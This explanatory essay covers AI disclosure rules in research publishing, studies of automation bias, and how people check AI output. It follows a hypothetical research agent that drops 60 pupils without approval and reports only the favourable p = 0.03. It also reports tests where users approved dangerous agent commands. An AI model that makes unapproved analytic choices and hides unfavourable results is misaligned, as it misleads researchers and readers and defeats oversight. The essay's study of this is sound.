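After the first audit, the team prepared a second set of claims for a person to judge, but withdrew it before anyone had recorded a decision. Some of the cards contained unfilled placeholders, or gave the location of a file where the reviewer needed the quoted source, so nobody could have reached a verdict from them. The set had still passed every automatic comparison with its frozen source, because those checks did not test whether a person could use the cards.

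The team then replaced the planned review with an attestation. Software ran process checks on all 167 claims, and the adjudicator examined five complete cards in depth. These five were the known overlap between earlier samples rather than a random selection, so they cannot support an estimate for the rest. The adjudicator signed a statement that they had reviewed the software's reports and examined the five cards, and that they took responsibility for the accurate reporting of both. Zhou and Yu modeled the statement on the certification of financial disclosures that company officers sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

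The signature makes one person accountable for a clearly defined piece of work, which a general promise of "human oversight" does not. But it covers how the checks were reported, not whether the evidence for the 167 claims is sufficient, and it rests on a close look at five claims, whereas the first audit judged 30. Zhou and Yu keep 10 of 30 as the result of the human audit and state that the attestation does not show that the work is good. A reader who saw only that a named person had signed for 167 checked claims could easily assume that the signature covers more than it does.

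#### Recorded decisions and thought

The project's record includes 53 amendments on which a person made the final decision. Before they collected any data, Zhou and Yu warned that a recorded decision "does not stand for actual cognitive investment". The record can also understate human work, because it omits objections that people raise aloud but never write down.

The red-line gate blocked the files in all three of its recorded runs on the project. The ledger contains 234 rulings on the passages it flagged, every one of them that the gate had raised a false alarm. Perhaps the gate's rules were too broad and someone confirmed this each time, or perhaps someone stopped looking after the first 20. The ledger would be complete in either case, just as the tutoring study's log would correctly record that the researcher approved the draft.

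## Disclosing the use of AI

Most readers of a paper never see an audit trail. At best they see a disclosure statement, a few sentences in which the authors describe how they used AI. Software can record an audit trail during the work, but authors usually write the statement afterwards, from memory, and seldom attach records that would let anyone check it.

Memory is a poor basis for disclosing AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote and developed ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially if they had mixed their work with the AI's.

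Resnik and colleagues give four reasons for disclosing what an agent did. Disclosure assigns credit fairly, helps others evaluate and reproduce the work, gives investigators a record if something goes wrong, and reassures readers that the research met ethical standards. The tutoring researcher could assign credit fairly by stating that an agent analysed the data. Helping others evaluate and reproduce the work requires telling them about the 60 missing pupils, but the researcher doesn't know about them, and even an honest author can disclose only what they have found out.

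A missing statement is also hard to interpret. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, list four possibilities: a paper's authors used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, concealed substantial use, or never considered the matter. One remedy under discussion is to require a statement from all authors, including those with nothing to disclose, as many journals do for conflicts of interest.

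### Which uses authors have to disclose

ICMJE's new section on AI is one of many sets of rules, which differ on when AI use must be disclosed. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, propose three categories. As Mirończuk summarises them, disclosure is mandatory when the use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shapes the text. Disclosure is optional for uses that depend on context, such as editing, finding references or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental help, such as a suggested phrase.

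The publisher PLOS has stricter rules. In an editorial on 2 December, PLOS Medicine (2026) outlined updates to them and offered authors, reviewers and readers more guidance on disclosure. The rules in force in April, which Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026) summarises, already required authors to disclose any contribution AI made to the study or the article. Authors had to name the tools, identify the parts affected and explain how they validated the output. The last requirement is the most useful because it covers the authors' own work as well as the software's.

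In February 2026 Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, proposed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* that disclosure should depend on the stage of research. Authors would have to declare AI use in study design, data collection, data cleaning, statistical analysis and code, but not in brainstorming, drafting, editing or translation.

Weaver and colleagues' draft standard instead bases the duty to disclose on whether AI substantively shaped or replaced human judgement, or otherwise substantively influenced the research or its reporting. Authors are to consider whether a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to assess the work. A later human check does not remove the duty to disclose, and many small uses can together be substantive.

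| Rule or proposal | An agent removes pupils from the data | An agent drafts the text | AI polishes the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik and Hosseini | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| PLOS, as of April 2026 | Required | Required | Required |
| Staiman | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Weaver and colleagues' draft | Required | Required if it affects meaning or substance | Generally not required |

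All four would have the tutoring researcher disclose the agent's work on the data. They disagree mostly about the use of AI on prose, where the boundaries are also least clear. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, observes that many journals require disclosure when AI edits a manuscript but not when it checks the grammar, and that these journals don't make the criteria clear. According to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, the publisher Sage instead decides by tool, requiring disclosure of ChatGPT but not of Grammarly, so whether a correction must be disclosed could depend on which program made it.

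Researchers are less concerned about data cleaning than these rules suggest. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, cleaning a dataset 3.24, writing code 2.96 and finding literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when respondents imagined that AI did most of the work under loose supervision. Based on these averages, Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses. Disclosure would be only "recommended" for data cleaning, so a researcher could comply without disclosing the step that changed the tutoring result.

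### Structured forms and contributor roles

Several disclosure forms now help authors include details they might otherwise omit. The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework, which Weaver published in 2024, divides the work into stages such as conceptualisation, analysis and drafting, so authors have to be more specific than "we used ChatGPT". The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) lists delegated tasks in broad and narrow categories and indicates how much human oversight each one needs. Its standard wording also states that the authors are entirely responsible for the manuscript.

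DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research) turns such categories into questions and generates a statement from the answers. Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested it with 31 academic authors, who wrote statements with and without the form. Statements written with it were about 20 words (127 characters) longer on average and met more of the completeness criteria. Participants were no less comfortable with these fuller statements. The study is small, and it did not measure whether the answers were true. DAISY could prompt the tutoring researcher to mention data cleaning, but the researcher would still have to open the agent's log to find out what the cleaning involved.

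CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is an older list of 14 roles, including "formal analysis" and "supervision", that many journals use to show what each author did. The roles describe kinds of work but do not identify who could approve or stop a particular step. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) separate an activity from the actor who carries it out and from the authority to make decisions about it. They point out that an AI agent with the role of "critic" may identify a problem without having the power to halt the work. In CRediT, "supervision" comes closest to such authority, but it covers a whole project rather than a particular step.

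In the tutoring study, the agent removed 60 pupils without asking the researcher, who therefore never used their authority to refuse. A CRediT entry that credited the researcher with supervision would conceal this. Zheng and colleagues add that formal authority can differ from real influence, since whoever selects the evidence others see can shape their decision. By presenting only p = 0.03, the agent did much to determine what the researcher approved.

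### How often authors disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), the largest study of compliance, found almost none. It examined 5,114 leading journals in January 2025, about 70% of which had an AI policy. Nearly all of these policies (3,556) allowed AI but required disclosure, and only 27 banned it.

He and Bu then estimated how much AI-assisted writing appeared in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. They compared the adjectives in the abstracts with patterns typical of human and AI text, a method that works for groups of papers but not for single ones. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Finally, they searched full texts for disclosures. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.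 Even then, the estimated share of papers with AI-assisted writing was roughly 40 times the share that disclosed it.

That ratio does not mean that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule, because many journals let authors leave polishing undisclosed and the method cannot distinguish polishing from writing whole paragraphs. The full texts also came disproportionately from open-access publishers. He and Bu counted only help with writing, so the 76 would not include a paper that disclosed only an agent's data analysis.

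*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) reports newer, higher figures from a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including ones behind subscriptions. Cokyasar read every apparent disclosure to confirm it and found that 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025 disclosed AI help with the text. Elsevier's articles account for much of the increase. In 2025, 7.0% of them had a statement, compared with 1.3% across the other publishers. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration, and Cokyasar concludes that the figures largely reflect where authors are asked to make one.

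Evidence from computer science is consistent with this. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI-use statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged a separate section on AI use. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where authors could use a checklist instead, 40% of accepted papers had such a statement. These authors know AI unusually well, so the difference from engineering may be due as much to the field as to the form.

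More disclosure statements do not necessarily provide more information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. About 97% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, but only 16% mentioned code, and 23% included a declaration of responsibility. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* (Zhan and Moore, 2026) reports that, among 10,000 biology preprints, 2,575 named an AI tool without giving a purpose and 216 named a tool and gave a purpose. The software that counted them may have missed purposes given elsewhere in the text, but the difference is large.

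### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Authors who expect disclosure to hurt them have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 3,000 participants. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, because the work seemed less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that trust fell less among people with a positive view of AI.

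In a case closer to research, Niszczota and Conway told 402 American laypeople about a scientist who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants judged delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted a scientist who did so less to oversee future projects, and expected the results to be less accurate. Mirończuk points out that the study did not tell participants how the scientist had checked the output. A disclosure statement with that information might have had a different effect.

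Specialists do not always react this way. *LLM or Human?* also tested how machine-learning experts rated research abstracts written by people, generated by AI, or edited by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing AI use changes the ratings that AI reviewers give. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the section on AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions from 0 to 10. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points, when the statement described an agent that had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step.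 All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Nobody seems to have tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human peer reviewer's rating.

Half a point can matter when many papers are close to the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. Where the agent statement had significantly lowered ratings, adding it led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a second review would have rejected anyway. These results come from one wording of the statement, and real conferences combine several reviews. But the statement that lowered ratings is the kind that the tutoring researcher ought to write, while the more familiar admission of using AI to polish prose did not lower them.

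The experiments measured how readers and reviewers react, not how authors decide whether to disclose. Fear of a penalty is a plausible reason for not disclosing, but not the only one. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons included believing that the use was appropriate and that AI had become normal. Authors who believe this might respond better to a clear question on the submission form than to reassurance about bias.

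Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an agent's experiments should examine the data and code instead of lowering the score. They suggest that conferences collect disclosure statements but consider withholding them from AI reviewers. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* instead proposes full disclosure to editors and disclosure to readers in proportion to the risk. Under either proposal, readers should still be told about the agent's role in the tutoring analysis, because they need this information to interpret the p-value.

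### Fuller reporting or plain accountability

Some researchers want disclosure statements to contain much more. Resnik and colleagues say scientists who use agents should report exactly what the agent contributed, such as whether it designed or ran the experiments, along with its name, version and training data. Zhan and Moore ask for the tool and version, the stage and scope of its use, and the extent of human checking. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the draft standard, argues that inconsistent rules confuse authors and editors. The team plans to refine a "Vancouver Standard" by early 2027.

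Staiman thinks journals should ask whether the data are reliable, the methods transparent and the results reproducible, rather than asking about AI use. Authors should take full responsibility "regardless of the tools used". In Staiman's view, editors have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate prompt logs, and vague, demanding rules lead authors to hide their use of AI. Since July 2026, the *European Journal of International Law* has required the authors' intellectual contribution to "clearly outweigh" the AI's. In *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Akira Kato similarly doubts that an outsider can judge this objectively, because it is already hard to decide when a human research assistant deserves co-authorship.

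The two sides disagree mainly over whether AI use in writing prose should be disclosed and how much detail to require. Staiman also wants researchers to declare AI use in data cleaning and analysis. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, combines both approaches in its August guidance, quoted in NISO (2026), which sets disclosure requirements and also holds authors responsible for the accuracy of all content, whoever or whatever produced it.

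Staiman has the better case on prose, because a reader of an empirical paper gains little from knowing that AI drafted a sentence if it is accurate and the author can defend it. The case for fuller reporting is stronger for statistics. A reader who reran the tutoring agent's script would reproduce p = 0.03 but would not learn that the agent had already obtained p = 0.09.

A declaration of responsibility would not supply that fact. Staiman would have authors tick boxes, including one to confirm that AI "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions". The tutoring researcher might tick it sincerely, not having noticed that there was a decision to make. Some respondents to Weaver and colleagues' consultation considered general statements of responsibility redundant, since authors already accept responsibility when they submit. Others thought that a public statement might make authors reflect.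 It would be more likely to do that if authors had to name the analytical decisions and who made them.

### Two statements for the tutoring study

A weak statement might read:

> The author used generative AI in this study, reviewed all of its output and takes full responsibility for the article.

The statement tells readers whom to contact, but not which system the author used, what it did or what "reviewed" involved. Most of the journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* expected a statement to name the tool, specify the task and accept responsibility. The researcher could do all three by naming the agent and adding that it cleaned the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text. Readers would then know where to look for problems, but they still wouldn't know that 60 pupils were missing.

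A strong statement requires the researcher to investigate first:

> An AI research agent (name, version and dates of use) cleaned the data, ran the analysis and drafted this article. It compared the test scores of all 1,000 pupils (p = 0.09), then removed 60 who had changed schools and compared the remaining 940 (p = 0.03). Nobody approved the removal beforehand. The author found it in the log, confirmed the school changes in the pupils' records and reran both analyses from the original file. The author chose the comparison of all 1,000 pupils as the main result. The log shows no other analyses of the scores. The author checked that every cited study exists, but not whether the agent missed relevant ones. The code and log, including all prompts, are in a public repository.

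This version identifies the decision, who made it and what the author checked afterwards. The author also admits a gap, as Weaver and colleagues' consultation suggests authors might do when they cannot fully check an output. A critic can open the log and see whether a remark in the prompts encouraged the agent to find that tutoring works.

The critic still has to trust that the log is complete. The statement also does not show that the author understands why removing pupils after seeing the result changes what the p-value means. An agent with access to the log could have written the whole statement, including the account of the author's checks.

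## Approval without examination: how well people oversee AI output

An author who says they reviewed an AI system's output implies that they would have noticed any important fault in it. All three models of the human's role depend on this assumption, because someone who approves a step, steers a project or signs a paper can act only on the faults they notice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Bainbridge had already argued in 1983, writing about process control, that automation can make a system harder for people to oversee. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply her warning to AI laboratories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In a 2010 synthesis summarised in *When Helpfulness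 Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide their limited attention.

### Faulty advice to doctors

Much of the experimental evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers can put errors into the advice and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

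About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with some faulty ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled.

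Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated AI's helpful and harmful effects by recording doctors' answers before they saw an AI system's. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered a question, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

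The relevant test of oversight is the 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so a persuasive answer may have influenced the rating as well as the final decision. Still, a wrong claim seems much harder to reject when it has a plausible reference, and AI-written papers contain many references.

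Some studies have found less harm. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 cases (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, so the more informative rate is 12 in 120, or 10%. People can also trust AI too little. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time when they had been right.

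### Faults in an AI-written analysis

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tutoring study. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to work with an AI agent on a model predicting which employees would leave. They stated in the instructions that the dataset did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent created a proxy for leaving from columns such as working hours. It then predicted that proxy from the same columns, so the resulting accuracy of above 90% was meaningless.

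Fifteen of the 20 participants built a model, and 11 of them built one with this fault. None of the 11 noticed, although four counted as experts by the study's measure. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

The participants then reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without using AI. The instructions described both as the work of their AI agent. The analysis was about whether employees who used an AI assistant spent their time differently. Ma and colleagues had planted eight faults.

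| Planted fault | Participants who raised it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Dropping everyone who never used the assistant | 14 |
| Measuring use in only one way | 12 |
| Comparing departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Choosing a bar chart of correlations for the managers | 8 |
| Applying an arbitrary cut-off to correlations and reading them as causes | 5 |
| Scaling a chart so that correlations near zero look large | 3 |
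| Describing steps that the code does not perform | 0 |
| Never stating that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

A reader can find the first five by thinking about the text, but finding the last three requires comparing the text with the code, the numbers or the chart, which almost nobody did.

The fault that most people caught resembles the missing pupils because it removed 519 of 10,500 rows. Twelve participants objected to it in the plan but only five in the finished analysis. Some may not have wanted to repeat themselves, but the drop suggests that an exclusion is easier to question before it has produced results. The plan and the analysis both stated the exclusion openly, whereas the tutoring agent never mentioned the missing pupils. The study was small, and only five participants worked as data scientists, so the exact counts matter less than the contrast between the two kinds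 of fault.

Reviewers of scientific papers also miss many errors, with or without AI. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. AI reviewers can do better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A tutoring paper that never mentions 60 excluded pupils has the same kind of fault. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many passages that were sound.

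Sometimes an analysis contains no error for even a careful reviewer to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with opposing prior beliefs reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then made 120 assessments of 40 of these analyses, without knowing that AI had produced them. They generally found no major methodological errors on either side. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and the problem was how the agent had chosen it.

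People seem to oversee AI better when they take part in the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes real experiments that one person ran with a team of AI agents. The lead agent made the most errors and corrected many of them itself. Among errors missed by whoever made them, the human often caught about as many as the lead agent did. The lead agent also noticed when the human supplied the wrong data folder. A person taking part in an experiment has expectations about what should happen next that someone reading a finished draft may lack.

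### How often users approve an agent's requests

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each person's coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

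The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than they would have had in their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither the study setting nor Anthropic's reason for publishing easily explains the decline over a session, which is what one would expect if people gradually stop reading.

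Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, though it may only mean that they had a better idea. This is another reason to ask for approval at the planning stage.

Interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) help explain both figures. Participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some kept prompting and approving but paid attention only to whether the final result worked. Others did not realise at the time that they had stopped overseeing the agent.

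### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

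Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

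The result is consistent with three explanations: the lost human review may have contributed little, automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have needed less correction. The company changed human review, automated review and its use of AI-written code in the same period, so the study cannot separate their effects. The result does make a sudden, large drop in quality unlikely.

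Reverts also count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. As He and colleagues point out, reverts do not capture other defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The measure would be weaker still in research, because a paper that reports p = 0.03 instead of 0.09 causes no obvious failure of the kind that makes software customers complain. A laboratory that doubled its output of papers with no increase in retractions would have learned very little about whether its checking still worked.

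Review may be becoming less thorough in AI research as well. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a researcher supervises several agents that produce 120 pages a day of drafts, code and results, and has three hours a day to review them. That allows a minute and a half per page. If examining a page properly, by opening the sources or following the code, takes six minutes, the researcher can examine 30 pages, a quarter of the output. Suppose also that faults are spread evenly and that a proper examination finds one in three, which is about the best rate peer reviewers achieved.

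| Pages per day | Time per page if the researcher reads everything | Share examined at six minutes a page | Share of all faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 minutes | 50% | 17% |
| 120 | 1.5 minutes | 25% | 8% |
| 240 | 45 seconds | 12.5% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the share examined halves when output doubles and reviewing time stays the same. Examining all 120 pages would take 12 hours a day. The researcher can't make up that much time by working harder, so they have to produce less, let software do some of the checking, or choose which pages to examine.

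Choosing the right things to check can completely change the result, since comparing 940 pupils with 1,000 takes only seconds. But the tutoring researcher would have had to know that the sample size was worth checking, which is easier to say once someone has found the error.

### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. The policies nevertheless make the algorithms look safe. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to justify, and if the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Where a law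 restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated, adding a person to approve the decisions may be enough to avoid the restriction.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then be able to examine that evidence.

The argument also applies to publishing. Springer Nature requires authors to oversee and verify AI data cleaning. This makes the practice sound safe, but the requirement comes with no evidence that authors can spot when AI has wrongly excluded data.

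One reply is that oversight is still better than nothing. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that European law rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement, but regards human oversight as a necessary safeguard. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which is to demand evidence for oversight rather than abolish it.

Better rules might also prepare people to oversee AI. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, given that the physicians in Pakistan had just taken a course on evaluating AI output.

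The dermatologists corrected far more answers than they spoiled, which is a good argument for giving doctors AI. But doctors are a good check on AI only if they and the AI together outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources. The trial did not establish that doctors with AI did better than the AI by itself.

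Perhaps the best reply is that most empirical studies use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes. A scientist with months to spend and a reputation to protect may check more carefully than a paid tester. A researcher can also usually open the script and run it again, which a welfare official cannot do. Green's claim that people are unable to oversee the system is therefore too strong for much AI-assisted research. The tutoring researcher was able to check but had no particular reason to. Remedies could give researchers a reason, though the thinner review at He and colleagues' company suggests that professional pride alone will not be enough.

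### Remedies for careless approval

Reviewers could decide what answer they expect before seeing the AI's, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, yet still abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's two leading answers gained 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right, and showed no clear gain on those it had got wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance, but they scored 25 points lower than the first group on the questions the model had got right. Working independently thus protects people from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice. Reviewers lose less, because they can read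 the AI's version afterwards.

Software can also prompt people to think before they accept an output. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments such prompts reduced over-reliance but made the software less pleasant to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared different types of prompt. Participants who received the "Assumptions" type missed the fewest errors, and those who received the "WhatIf" type missed the most.

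Writing down "1,000 pupils, all included" before opening the draft would probably have been enough for the tutoring researcher. Unlike a general intention to read critically, an expectation that specific can conflict with the draft.

**Warnings from other AI systems.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports one of the few randomised trials of a remedy. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a red, amber or green signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal helped physicians decide which cases to check closely, which is useful when their attention is limited. It would not help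 with faults that all three models overlook, and Litvak's results suggest that models often overlook omissions.

A laboratory could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many they find. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 20 planted errors (30%) and 3 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the output probably contained about ten real errors, and the reviewer missed about seven. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before publication.

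Planting errors might also make reviewers more careful, but this is less certain. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work with an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less, but that doesn't mean they checked its output better. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also look only for the kinds that colleagues tend to plant.

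Thoroughly checking a few papers chosen at random may achieve more than glancing at all of them. If a laboratory produces 50 papers a year, five of which have a serious fault, and rebuilds the analysis of ten chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one faulty paper. If only one paper is faulty, the chance is 20%. Random checks are therefore a good way to reveal a recurring problem, such as an agent that repeatedly drops data, but they give little protection against a fault in any particular paper.

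They might also encourage care in the papers nobody checks. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. A sentence in a journal's policy may not make researchers feel accountable, but a real chance of having to explain their analysis next month seems more likely to.

Someone other than the author should check the AI's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody oversee output they would benefit from approving. The tutoring researcher's publication depends on approving p = 0.03.

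**Defending claims orally.** Mirończuk would question authors in person, without AI. Bodkin and colleagues want AI laboratories to hold similar "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it. At least one of them would have to understand each key aspect of the work, though nobody would need to understand all of it. A team that failed would have to stop developing that work until it had fixed the problem, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

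These audits are as untested as Mirończuk's proposal. Ma and colleagues provide indirect support, because they interviewed participants afterwards about their own models. Two designers could answer none of the questions about how their models worked, although their notebooks contained everything the task required. An examiner who saw only the notebooks would have marked them complete. Across the study, the people who understood their work best had finished less of it, so a laboratory that introduces oral questioning should expect fewer papers.

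The questions can be simple. "How many pupils did you start with, and how many are in the analysis?" would have sent the tutoring researcher back to the data file.

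## Errors, sanctions and blame: who answers when the work fails

If nobody asks that question, the tutoring paper appears with p = 0.03, and the missing pupils are discovered later, if at all. When someone finds an error, the record needs correcting and a person may deserve a penalty. Journals and universities usually expect the named authors to make the correction and bear any penalty, but how firmly they act depends largely on how easy the error is to prove.

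### Invented references

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published an analysis of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The company found about 100 references to nonexistent works in about 50 of the papers. Some had a plausible title and invented authors, and others garbled the details of a real paper. Binkyte and colleagues cite the finding as an example of how AI can undermine ordinary scholarly checking.

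About 1% of the papers NeurIPS accepted had at least one invented reference, and several reviewers had read each of those papers without objecting. Only about one reference in 1,900 was invented if each paper listed 40, and NeurIPS replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

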